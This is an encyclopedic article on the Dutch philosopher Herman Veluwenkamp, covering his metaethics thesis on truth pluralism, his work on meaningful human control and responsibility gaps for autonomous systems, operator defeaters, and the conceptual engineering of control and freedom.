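# Herman Veluwenkamp: career and philosophical work on responsibility, control and technology

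## Career, and the doctoral work on moral truth (to 2021)

Herman Veluwenkamp is a Dutch philosopher at the University of Groningen. Throughout his work, he asks who is morally responsible when an autonomous machine, one that acts without direct human guidance, does harm. He also asks whether "responsibility" and "control", as people now understand them, are the right concepts for answering that question.

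The first question concerns the *responsibility gap*, which arises when an artificial agent causes harm that seems to call for blame, but no human can rightly be blamed. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn and so come to behave in ways their makers cannot predict. Robert Sparrow raised it in 2007 for autonomous weapons. If such a weapon selects and bombs surrendering soldiers, the programmer may not have foreseen the attack and the commander may not have ordered it. The second question belongs to *conceptual engineering*, the practice of evaluating concepts and then introducing, revising or dropping them, instead of only describing them.

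Veluwenkamp's arguments also rely on a distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of acting in a certain way. A *motivating reason* is the consideration or mental state that moves someone to act, and it may rest on a mistake. A driver who brakes hard because she mistakes a blowing bag for a child has a motivating reason to brake, but she lacks the matching normative reason because there is no child in the road. Philosophers have long puzzled over what sort of fact a normative reason could be, and Veluwenkamp worked on questions of this kind before he wrote about machines.

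### Posts and public roles

He took his doctorate at Groningen, where he was already publishing from the Faculty of Philosophy in 2017. He defended his thesis on 10 December 2020, according to the University of Groningen's *PhD ceremonies Faculty of Philosophy 2020*. By then he also had a post at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). *Inferentialist Truth Pluralism* (Veluwenkamp, 2021), which the journal accepted eleven days before the defence, lists addresses for him at both universities. At Delft he belonged to the section for ethics and philosophy of technology, and he was still publishing from there in 2022.

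By 2023 he was back in Groningen. The university's Humane AI Group RUG currently lists him as assistant professor in Normative Ethics and the Digital Society. A 2023 university news item, *Dr Mathieu Paapst appointed chair of data and technology ethics committee*, gives him the higher rank of associate professor, but the group's title is safer to use because it is more specific. The University of Groningen's page *dr. H.M. Veluwenkamp* lists Ethics, Ethics of AI and Social Contract Theory among his courses for 2024/25.

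That news item concerned the municipality of Groningen's ethics committee for data and technology, on which he sits. The city council had asked for an independent committee in 2021, and the municipal executive set it up in 2023. The municipality wanted a member who knew how to use algorithms well, which it called a field of its own, and gave Veluwenkamp that seat, according to its note on the choice of members (Gemeente Groningen, *Bijlage 2 Toelichting samenstelling ethische commissie data en technologie*). The University of Groningen's *Faculteit Wijsbegeerte* page reported his appointment as vice-chair on 30 November 2023. It is uncertain whether he still holds that office, since the university's staff page of 20 May 2025 lists him only as a member.

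The same page lists Veluwenkamp as a member of a Dutch standards committee that is drafting control measures for risk-profiling algorithms, which public bodies use to decide whom to check. It also lists him on the team at TU Delft's Centre for Meaningful Human Control, which opened on 1 October 2024. His editorship at the Dutch journal *Filosofie & Praktijk* has probably ended, since the University of Groningen's version of the page listed it on 7 April 2025 but no longer did six weeks later.

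Veluwenkamp has also worked with members of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a ten-year Dutch research programme on how technologies such as AI and robotics challenge the concepts and values that people appeal to in moral thinking. The Dutch research council funds the programme through its largest competitive grant scheme, and Delft is one of the partner universities, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)*. The bibliography dblp, under *Herman Veluwenkamp*, lists a 2024 paper he wrote with Jeroen Hopster, Sebastian Köhler and Guido Löhr. Hopster is a researcher in the programme, according to 4TU.Ethics' *Jeroen Hopster*. Veluwenkamp's own list of positions includes no post in ESDiT, so his recorded tie to the programme is co-authorship.

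### Moral truth without moral facts

The thesis, *Objectivity without Reality: Implications of Conceptual Role Semantics in Metaethics*, was about metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. It did not deal with machines or moral responsibility. The title points to a central problem in metaethics, which is whether moral claims can be objectively true without moral facts in the world. Most people think that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. That suggests there are moral facts to discover, but many philosophers cannot see where in the world such facts would be.

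According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, theories of this family explain the meaning of an expression by how people use it. On the versions relevant here, a word's meaning lies in its role in reasoning, so "wrong" can have a meaning without standing for a property of wrongness. This leaves open what it takes for a sentence containing "wrong" to be *true*, which is the subject of both of Veluwenkamp's metaethics papers from these years.

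The earlier paper, *Parfit’s and Scanlon’s Non-Metaphysical Moral Realism as Alethic Pluralism* (Veluwenkamp, 2017), deals with two leading moral philosophers, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon. Both held that there are irreducible truths about what people have reason to do, and that these truths need no special realm of things to make them true. Veluwenkamp agreed with earlier critics that neither had developed the idea far enough, and he set out to supply the missing account and then test it.

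He took the test from a dispute between realists and Simon Blackburn, for whom "kicking dogs is wrong" expresses disapproval of kicking dogs. Blackburn denies that kicking dogs would be right if we all came to like it. He argues that anyone who accepts that conditional is letting sentiment dictate how to treat dogs, which is itself a moral stance, and a repugnant one. Veluwenkamp says this gives Blackburn *perspectival* mind-independence, meaning that a person's actual attitudes fix the correct standards, even for imagined cases in which those attitudes are different. Realists want more, because on Blackburn's account someone else could approve of kicking dogs and, from her own perspective, make no mistake. *Non-perspectival* mind-independence excludes this by requiring a correct standard to be correct from all possible perspectives. Unless Parfit and Scanlon can deliver that, their view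 is no more realist than Blackburn's.

The account starts from Scanlon's remark that mathematics, science and morality each have their own standards for settling questions. Veluwenkamp reads this as *alethic pluralism*, or truth pluralism, the view that more than one property can make a statement true. A claim in physics is true if it corresponds to reality. A moral claim is true if it has *superwarrant*, a notion he takes from the truth pluralist Michael Lynch. A claim has superwarrant if believing it is warranted at some stage of inquiry and no later stage would defeat that warrant.

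On this reading, the order of explanation differs between domains. In science, things with causal powers exist, and statements are true because of them. In mathematics, the true statements come first, and because "2 is a number" is true by the standards of arithmetic, we may say that the number 2 exists. Morality works like mathematics. If "there is a reason to give Anna her money back" would survive all further inquiry, it is true, and so reasons exist, without our having to locate them among physical particles.

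Disagreement raises a problem for Parfit and Scanlon. Both justify moral beliefs by reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases to one another until they fit. People who begin with different convictions may reach different conclusions this way. We could try to exclude bad starting points, but which ones are bad is itself a normative question. If we use reflective equilibrium to answer it, the same question arises about the starting points of that exercise, and so on without end. If we answer it some other way, we did not need reflective equilibrium.

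A defender might say instead that human beings share most of their basic convictions because they share an evolutionary past. Veluwenkamp replies with a thought experiment. Suppose we meet a society whose members believe they ought to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. If they began with roughly our convictions, they must have reasoned badly somewhere. But if they turn out to be another species, an undiscovered branch of Cro-Magnon man in which evolution instilled different evaluative tendencies, they need not have reasoned badly. Their word "ought\*" guides action as our "ought" does but applies to different acts, so it can be true both that we ought not to sacrifice the child and that they ought\* to.

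Following Matti Eklund, Veluwenkamp considers two options. The first is that there is a further question about which society is *really* right. But that question can't be put into words, because "really ought" and "really ought\*" just repeat the two verdicts. The second is that there is no further question, in which case a different psychology makes different standards correct, and non-perspectival mind-independence is lost. Combining everyone's starting points into one common equilibrium doesn't help either, because removing the dissenters would then be a way of reaching moral truth, and encountering a larger society with abhorrent views would oblige us to move towards those views.

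Veluwenkamp presents the result as conditional on his reading of Parfit, which is open to challenge. Mintz-Woo (2018), in *On Parfit's Ontology*, stresses that for Parfit moral truths are true "in the strongest sense" and are neither fictions nor deflated truths. A follower of Parfit could therefore refuse to equate moral truth with superwarrant, because superwarrant depends on inquirers. She would then need another way to explain how moral claims can be true when nothing in reality makes them true, which is what Veluwenkamp was trying to explain on Parfit's behalf.

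### Inferentialism and truth

In 2021 he used much of the same material to argue for the other side. *Inferentialist Truth Pluralism* is for philosophers who already doubt that there are mind-independent moral facts and who like inferentialism, Robert Brandom's version of the idea that meaning is use. For Brandom, the meaning of a sentence is its role in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. For example, someone who calls a thing a bird ought to accept that it can fly or give a reason why it can't, such as that it is a penguin.

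Inferentialists usually add *deflationism* about truth, the view that there is nothing more to "it is true that the car is beautiful" than that the car is beautiful. They therefore don't have to look for a property of beauty, or of wrongness, to which true sentences correspond. But deflationism faces two objections. Most deflationists now grant that truth is a property but call it an insubstantive one, and it is hard to say what that means. They also deny that truth explains anything, so they cannot use it to explain why it is correct to believe what is true. Veluwenkamp does not regard these objections as fatal, but he wants inferentialism not to depend on answering them.

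His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of inferential role. A *narrow* role consists only of moves from sentences to sentences, while a *wide* role also involves things outside language. "Red" has a wide role because a speaker can move to "it is red" from a red thing in front of them as well as from "it is scarlet". Veluwenkamp connects these roles to truth using Matthew Chrisman's proposal that a sentence's truth-conditions spell out what a speaker commits to by asserting it.

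Veluwenkamp's example is "I ought to give the money back to Anna". Anyone who asserts this must accept that giving the money back is not impermissible, and that anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances ought to do the same. Likewise, anyone who says that giving it back is not optional must accept that they ought to do it. These commitments are themselves moral sentences, and spelling out what they commit the speaker to yields more moral sentences, never a moral object that the first sentence has to match. Spelling out "the car is red" does lead to something the sentence has to match, the car's being red. Correspondence is therefore the natural account of truth for talk about cars, while superwarrant is enough for moral talk. For an inferentialist, a belief has warrant when one is entitled to the commitments that follow from it. The sentence about Anna is superwarranted, and therefore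 true, if that entitlement would hold at some stage of inquiry and at every later stage.

Having two truth properties makes it hard to explain how a valid argument preserves truth. Take the argument "If winter is coming, you ought to build a higher wall; winter is coming; so you ought to build a higher wall." If the second premise is true by correspondence and the conclusion by superwarrant, they seem to share no property that the argument could preserve. Veluwenkamp adopts Lynch's answer that "true" names a single property, whose essential features include truisms such as that it is correct to believe what is true. Correspondence and superwarrant each *manifest* that property, which means that we can know a priori that its essential features are among theirs. The premises and the conclusion therefore share one property, and because truth is substantive on this view, it can explain the truisms.

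Veluwenkamp responds to the worry that a substantive notion of truth makes the use theory of meaning redundant, since it seems truth-conditions could then explain meaning directly. He answers that there may be other grounds for keeping the use theory, and that Lynch's truth property is little more than a bundle of truisms, so thin that nobody has shown it could explain meaning.

It is less clear that moral words have a narrow role at all. People often draw moral conclusions from plain facts, as in "I borrowed the money, so I ought to return it." "Borrowed" is tied to events in the world, so it connects the network around the sentence about Anna to something outside language. Veluwenkamp assumes that the supporting claims are also normative, which excludes such premises. In *Metasemantics for the Relaxed*, Tiefensee finds another link to the world, from moral words to action. Neither link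 introduces a moral fact for the sentence to match, so an antirealist can accept both, but they weaken the step from "narrow" to "true by superwarrant". Veluwenkamp's fallback is that he needs only some domain with a narrow role, which need not be morality. This preserves the general thesis but makes it much less relevant to ethics.

The most serious objection is one Veluwenkamp raised himself in 2017, against Parfit and Scanlon. He argued that superwarrant cannot make moral truth hold from every perspective, so the society that sacrifices children may still be right by its own standard. Veluwenkamp concedes that superwarrant falls short of the objectivity moral realists look for. But as many metaethicists see it, deflationism does too, so he replies that an antirealist loses no objectivity by replacing deflationism with superwarrant. The antirealist can also still distinguish being justified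 from being right, because later inquiry can overturn a belief that is well supported today. This reply works for antirealists, but realists will see it as an admission that antirealism offers only a lesser kind of objectivity.

The case of "ought" and "ought\*" also raises the question of what two communities should do once they know of each other's word. In *Metaethics and the Conceptual Ethics of Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett treat the question of which normative concepts to use as a project separate from metaethics, and warn of the fallacies that come from confusing the two. The question is awkward to ask about "ought", because "which word should we use?" already contains a "should". It is less awkward to ask about words like "control" and "responsibility", and Veluwenkamp began to do so at Delft.

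## Delft: what human control over machines requires (2021 to 2025)

When Veluwenkamp began working on control at Delft, his colleagues Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already proposed a detailed theory of it. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force, and so remain responsible for it, but nobody had worked out exactly what it required. Putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may only press a button when a light goes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets out two conditions that designers could work towards, and Veluwenkamp's arguments start from these.

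### The tracking and tracing conditions

Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons and act on them. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to do it, so his process fails this test. A brainwashed person's process may respond to reasons, but it is not his own because someone else implanted it.

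Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. Their *tracking condition* requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts of its environment. The reasons may be those of designers, legislators or others, not only the operator's. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who held that we know something only if we would not believe it if it were false. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it relied on snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

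The *tracing condition* requires that a system's outcomes can be traced to at least one suitably able and aware human involved in its design or use. It is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive well when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. With a machine, the outcome may trace back to someone other than the person operating it. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements, which creates a responsibility gap.

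This leaves open which reasons a system should track when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. When a car steers right, the most *proximal* reason is the driver's intention to steer right. Her plans to leave the motorway, get home and go to bed early are more *distal*, and the laws and norms of society are more distal still. A car could follow a proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy is driving manually through fog towards a wreck she cannot see. She intends to keep going straight, but she also intends to get home safely, so the car swerves.

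Mecacci and Santoni de Sio contrast this with a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, but its designers had not equipped it, once he stopped supervising it, to fulfil his more distal intention of arriving safely. They conclude that more automation can give people more meaningful control.

### Which reasons should a system track?

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions and plans are not, strictly speaking, reasons. Other writers on the framework had used "reasons" for anything that motivates and explains behaviour. The tracking condition could therefore refer either to motivating reasons, which he treats as mental states, or to normative reasons.

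His example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. She could also misjudge what counts as a reason for what. Such mistakes matter more with weapons, because a weapon that tracked its commander's mistaken belief could kill the wrong people. The distinction between motivating and normative reasons applies at every point on the proximity scale, since a driver can be wrong about whether steering right leads off the motorway or whether an early night will help her career.

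To show which kind of reason the framework needs, Veluwenkamp returns to the theory it came from. Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain why someone in the grip of an irresistible addiction is not responsible for taking drugs. She has motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one, and she acts on them without difficulty. But she cannot act on her normative reasons to stop, such as the better life she would have. Her lack of control is a failure to respond to normative reasons. If the tracking condition is plausible because of theories of this kind, it must concern normative reasons too.

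The argument is conditional, and someone could defend the motivating version on other grounds. It also fits badly with one of the framework's own verdicts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. On the normative reading, the weapon seems to fail the condition, although she is plainly to blame. A defender of Veluwenkamp could reply that Fischer and Ravizza require only a *capacity* to respond to normative reasons. The commander and her weapon together had that capacity, since she could have recognised the reasons against the attack and held the weapon back. Without this reply, the case suggests that blame does not depend on tracking, which is close to Veluwenkamp's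 own conclusion.

### The incompatibility argument

The second half of Veluwenkamp's paper concerns a distinction that Thomas Nagel introduced. A reason is *agent-relative* if it refers back to the person who has it, as when I should visit a woman because she is *my* mother. It is *agent-neutral* if it does not, as when I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are of the second sort. Veluwenkamp argues that the framework, as its defenders present it, cannot accept this:

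1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
4. The framework is therefore incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

He supports the first premise by asking why people wanted meaningful human control. Sparrow's worry about weapons was that someone must be answerable for deaths in war. There must be a responsible person, and we must be able to find out who it is. Suppose a drone counted as under control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. However attractive that goal is, this definition would not help us decide who should answer for an unjust killing.

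The second premise comes from what defenders of the framework had written. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps to determine who controls it. Work on convoys of automated trucks had gone further and treated drivers as fully responsible to the extent that a vehicle responds to their intentions. The idea is appealing because it can connect a person to a harm they did not directly cause.

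For the third, Veluwenkamp imagines a self-driving car whose operators and designers all have reasons bearing on what it should do. If utilitarianism is true, they all have the same reasons, so the fact that the car tracks those reasons cannot show which of them is responsible.

He sees three possible solutions. Defenders could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many versions of consequentialism. They could let systems track motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, giving up the second premise. In his view, systems should still track normative reasons, shared or not, but tracing alone determines who is responsible.

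The third premise is the weakest. Agent-neutral reasons are reasons that anyone would have *in the same circumstances*, as Veluwenkamp says of the reason to drive carefully, and operators and designers are seldom in the same circumstances. Suppose a car with a poor night sensor hits a cyclist. Everyone had the same reason to want the cyclist unharmed, but a utilitarian judges each person by what that person could have done. The driver could have braked that evening but didn't know about the fault, whereas the engineer knew about it and could have replaced the sensor a year earlier. We can therefore ask which of them failed to do what the shared reasons supported.

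People can also differ in this way because of their roles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that whether someone is in control depends partly on their position in a recognised structure of duties. A utilitarian can accept such duties, since dividing the work of preventing accidents is likely to prevent more accidents.

This defends less of the tracking condition than it seems to. We identify the engineer by role, ability and knowledge, which are largely what the tracing condition covers. A car that brakes for a cyclist responds to the same fact whether we call it the driver's reason or the engineer's. Veluwenkamp is therefore right that tracking *by itself* cannot identify the responsible person, but tracking could still have an important role. If the car fails to respond to cyclists in the dark, investigators know whose work to examine first. His preferred solution still works if tracing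 determines who is responsible and failures of tracking serve as evidence.

### When reasons do not settle the matter

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) makes two objections to Veluwenkamp's version of tracking. In the first, a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The normative reasons are against the trip, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. A follower of Veluwenkamp can answer that respect for a passenger's own decisions is itself a normative reason to obey. That answer keeps motivating reasons out of the tracking condition, but designers still need to know how much weight to give a user's choice.

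The second objection is that normative reasons often fail to settle what to do. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it is hard to believe they are exactly equal. Kozlovski adds the case of an officer who must decide how to deal with soldiers who mutinied over unpaid wages. Software could assign a number to every consideration and calculate a best response, but the numbers would be invented. Telling designers to track normative reasons does not help, because those reasons leave the choice open.

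This shows that Veluwenkamp's instruction is incomplete, but it may still be possible to follow. Kozlovski assumes that a system that tracks reasons must also choose a course of action by weighing them against each other. A system could instead exclude the options that the reasons rule out and let a human choose among the rest. Kozlovski notes that under a similar proposal, in which systems make no recommendation in such cases, a system may be of little use if the cases are common.

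The problem also affects tracing, on which Veluwenkamp's preferred solution relies entirely for responsibility. A doctor might follow a system's advice to give an organ to one patient when the reasons equally allowed her to choose another. If the system reports only the first patient's age, she cannot explain why the second patient was not chosen. Kozlovski concedes, however, that for blame it may be enough to know that the decision did not rest on bad reasons. The problem therefore limits the doctor's ability to justify her choice more than our ability to decide whether she is blameworthy.

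### Four properties for designers

Veluwenkamp was also one of thirteen researchers, from fields including engineering, design and philosophy, who tried to turn the two conditions into guidance for engineers. Their paper, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2022), works through two imagined systems. One is a car that can complete a whole trip while its driver stays alert, but does not monitor whether the driver is alert. The other scores job applicants from video interviews, using their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Neither the applicants nor the employer learns how it arrives at a score.

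The group first wants designers to state the situations in which a system *ought* to operate, as well as those in which it can. For the car, designers would have to consider safety, travel time and the independence it could give older people. For the hiring software, they would weigh the employer's aim of reducing discrimination against applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves.

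People and software also need compatible models of the task and of each other. If a driver assumes their car is in control while the software is set to rely on the driver, nobody is steering. In hiring, the employer, the applicant and the software must use terms like "creativity" or "teamwork" in the same sense.

The third property most directly concerns who is responsible. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver may have final authority over the car but be unable to exercise it because they have lost track of the road or are out of practice. The same is true of a manager who approves the software's recommendations without assessing the applicants herself. This property makes the tracing condition more specific, because it rules out naming a person as responsible if they could never have intervened.

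Finally, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want explicit links between what the software does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. People should know what they are answerable for when they make a decision, and investigators should be able to trace a harm back to the decisions behind it. For example, a car that pulls over at the scene of an accident should remind its driver of the duty to help.

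The group regards all four properties as necessary but not sufficient. It also treats them as matters of degree, without saying how much of each is enough. Its members reasoned their way to the list together and illustrated it with the two scenarios, so the paper contains no evidence that systems with these properties leave fewer responsibility gaps.

### Telling when an algorithm is wrong

Having authority over a system helps little if you cannot tell when its output is wrong. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (2022; journal issue 2023), Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call users *epistemically dependent* on a system when they have difficulty checking its outputs independently. Making the algorithm transparent does not always help, because a user can fully understand an algorithm that decides by tossing a coin and still not know whether its answer is right.

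They propose that designers build in *defeaters*, information that gives an operator reason to doubt or reject an output. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the output is false, while an *undercutting* defeater weakens the support that the system gives it. Both were relevant when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. An operator had forgotten to reset the range of the identification system, which picked up a stationary aircraft at an Iranian base and labelled the approaching airliner military. The commercial flight log was a rebutting defeater, and a warning about the range setting would have been an undercutting one.

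They take their definitions of rebutting and undercutting defeaters from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen. Let H be the claim that an application for benefits is fraudulent, E the fact that an algorithm flags it, and D the defeater. D is rebutting if it makes H less likely both with the flag and without it: P(H | E and D) < P(H | E), and P(H | D) < P(H). D is undercutting if learning it reduces how strongly E supports H, measured by log[P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]. Suppose the algorithm flags 80% of fraudulent applications and 10% of honest ones, a ratio of 8. If we learn that it flags 40% of honest applicants who have dual nationality, the ratio for them drops to 2, and a flag is much weaker evidence of fraud.

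This resembles what happened at the Dutch tax agency, which from 2013 used an algorithm to give benefits applications a risk score. The algorithm wrongly marked many people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters, and the affair helped bring down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. At the first stage of review, officials learned only whether an application was suspicious, because managers had deliberately given them as little information as possible.

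If the algorithm flagged an honest parent with dual nationality, the official would, on Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's proposal, also see which features weighed most and how uncertain the result was. If nationality weighed heavily, that would give the official reason to distrust the flag. The software could then rerun the case with a different nationality, and if the flag disappeared, that would be a sign of bias. Other records might show that the parent had lived at the stated address and paid taxes there for years, which would count against fraud because an earlier group of fraudsters had used fake addresses. Once told what had raised suspicion, the parent could send confirmation from the childcare provider. The official could then reject the flag or pass the case on for fuller review.

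Buijsman and Veluwenkamp classify the test with changed nationality as a rebutting defeater. By Kotzen's definition it looks more like an undercutting defeater, because it shows that the flag is poor evidence but not that the parent is honest. The difference matters because an official with only undercutting defeaters still has no positive reason to approve the application.

Their method is to list the ways a system can fail and prepare defeaters for each. A system may be inaccurate or biased, it may lack relevant information, or the world may have changed since its training. In the Dutch case, the fraudsters had moved to other regions and methods, and nobody had updated the model. Some systems, such as software meant to predict criminality from faces, rest on correlations with no causal basis. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp know of no ready tool for detecting this problem, and advise designers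 to consult the science before building anything.

In 2025 the two returned to the idea in *Design for operator contestability*, which the University of Groningen lists with the subtitle "control over autonomous systems by introducing defeaters". Defeaters give operators control only if operators can act on them. The Vincennes had the flight log on board, but sharp turns scattered the papers. Recruiters who use interview-scoring software can often watch the recordings, but rarely have time. The third of the four design properties implies that an official who sees good evidence against a flag likewise needs the time and authority to overrule it.

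The evidence that such tools work is limited. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite a 2019 experiment by Dodge and colleagues, in which showing users how an output would change with a protected feature such as race helped them notice bias. They also cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people made better decisions when warned that a case was unlike the training data. These results support individual tools, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report no trial of a full set of defeaters. They acknowledge that checking defeaters takes time, and that users may struggle to combine conflicting information and make worse decisions in some cases. They leave open how strong a defeater must be before an operator sees it, which probably depends on the stakes.

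## How technology unsettles concepts, and how to revise them (2022 to 2026)

An engineer would say that a driver controls a car as long as she can physically intervene. On the Delft account, she can still lack meaningful human control, for instance because she does not know when to intervene. The two sides may agree on every fact about the car and the driver, but they disagree about what ought to count as control.

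Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, describes an older case of the same problem from medicine. Some patients had lost brain stem activity and could not breathe unaided, but their hearts kept beating with the help of ventilators. They were dead by the test of brain activity but alive by the test of heartbeat, which disoriented doctors and relatives. The question was which facts make someone dead, so more medical facts could not have settled it. The new concept of "brain death" was a response to that question.

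Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022), in *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, argue that philosophers in many debates about technology are doing conceptual engineering without calling it that. Following John Rawls, they distinguish a concept from its *conceptions*, the different ways of making it precise. Two people can share the concept of justice but disagree about which principles are just because they have different conceptions of it. A conception that has served well for a long time may lead to verdicts that conflict with our moral judgements when a new technology changes the circumstances. They call this conception *operative* and the one we should use instead the *target*.

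### Control, critical thinking and freedom

Their first case is control. The engineer's conception has the odd result that social media developers seem to have no control over what their algorithms do. If responsibility requires control, the developers are not to blame for the harm, and blaming the users or the algorithms is implausible. Veluwenkamp and colleagues prefer the tracking and tracing conditions, but only for autonomous systems. Those conditions refer to design histories, so they help little in deciding whether someone controls her own arm.

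Lavinia Marin wrote the second case, on critical thinking. After the Second World War, educators promoted critical thinking to help citizens see through propaganda. They understood it as a set of individual skills and virtues that people use when a question calls for real effort. On social media, users cannot tell which posts call for effort, and they cannot scrutinise every post. Blaming users also excuses the platforms, which show people what they already agree with. Marin proposes that critical thinking belongs to the thinker and the environment together, so platforms need to be designed to encourage it. This case for revision is weaker than the one for control, because we can blame platforms for hindering critical thinking while still treating it as an individual's ability.

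The third case, by Jonne Maas and Marianna Capasso, concerns freedom. They think that the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which data on millions of unsuspecting Facebook users went into political profiling, restricted freedom, and that the operative conception of freedom as *non-interference* cannot explain how. On this conception, which liberals have often held, a person is free to the extent that nobody intentionally restricts her options. The affair seems to have taken no options away from users, who could still read, say and vote for what they liked, so on this conception they were as free as before.

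They find the explanation in the power that platforms have, whether or not the platforms use it. Francis Fukuyama and his co-authors had compared this power to a loaded gun left on a table, which is unsafe even if nobody has picked it up. The comparison fits Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner's *republican* conception of freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has unaccountable power to interfere with you. A slave whose master leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit and Skinner were concerned with the relation between citizens and the state, and Maas and Capasso apply their conception to users and technology companies.

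A liberal could reply that the affair was wrong because it involved manipulation and a breach of privacy, and that not every wrong is a loss of freedom. She could add that unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. To answer her, Maas and Capasso need the judgement that users are unfree even if the companies will never interfere. The affair cannot support that judgement, because someone did use the power.

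### Choosing a conception before building

Designers have to settle such disputes, because what they build depends on the answer. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, start from Design for Values, a method in which designers translate a value into norms for a particular setting, and then those norms into technical requirements. If the value is democracy, designers who think voting is central to it will develop secure voting technology, while those who think contestation is central will work on ways to inform people and let them protest. Veluwenkamp did this research as part of the ESDiT programme.

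With autonomous weapons, the choice of conception can decide whether designers may build the product at all. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven define a conception by its inferential role, which is what someone who applies the word must also accept. They compare two conceptions of control:

- **Operational control**, which they find in Sparrow's argument against such weapons: if a person controls an outcome, she is or was able to influence it causally.
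- **Robust tracking control**, which Johannes Himmelreich proposed: if a person controls an outcome, it tracks her decisions. There is an order she can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't.

Suppose the designers want someone to be responsible for what the weapon does, and agree that responsibility requires control. They cannot build an autonomous weapon under the first conception of control, because its autonomy excludes direct human influence, but they can under the second if the weapon carries out orders reliably. A manufacturer would have an obvious motive to choose the second, so designers need a way to choose that does not depend on which product they want to make.

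Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven recommend choosing the conception that best fulfils the concept's function. Designers first work out what the concept does now, either from its history or from typical uses. Miranda Fricker, for instance, studied blame through the case in which I tell you, with feeling, that you have wronged me, and concluded that the purpose of blame is to make wrongdoers see things from the wronged person's side. Designers then ask whether the function is worth keeping. Sally Haslanger argues that our concepts of race and gender help legitimise discrimination, and she wants to replace them with versions that help fight it. Once designers know which function they want, they can keep a current conception, convert one from another context or create a new one.

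Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven give the example of a non-profit organisation that wants to build an alternative to Facebook without limiting its users' freedom. If freedom is the absence of external obstacles, the network should interfere with users as little as possible. If it is self-determination, the network should help users achieve the goals that matter to them. Neither requirement would change the imbalance of power between a company and its users. If freedom is non-domination, that imbalance is the problem, and they conclude that the organisation should decentralise the network, for example with a blockchain.

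They arrive at freedom as non-domination by assuming that the word "free" serves to indicate that a person stands in a desirable relation to the powerful. They admit this is simplistic and offer it only as an illustration, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who thinks the word serves to indicate which options people have would choose non-interference by the same method. Non-domination does not require decentralisation. Republicans also want people to be able to contest decisions and hold the powerful to account, and a central network under a strong regulator might achieve this, although engineers cannot create a regulator as they can a decentralised network.

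### Which functions matter

The method therefore depends heavily on what a function is. Veluwenkamp examined this question with Sebastian Köhler, a philosopher at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. In *Conceptual Engineering*, Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024) reject two standard answers. The first is a concept's *etiological* function, the effect that explains why the concept exists or persists. If Haslanger is right, our concepts of race may persist because they legitimise discrimination, but that gives us no reason to make them better at it. The second is a concept's *system* function, its contribution to what some larger system can do, but that system may not be worth supporting.

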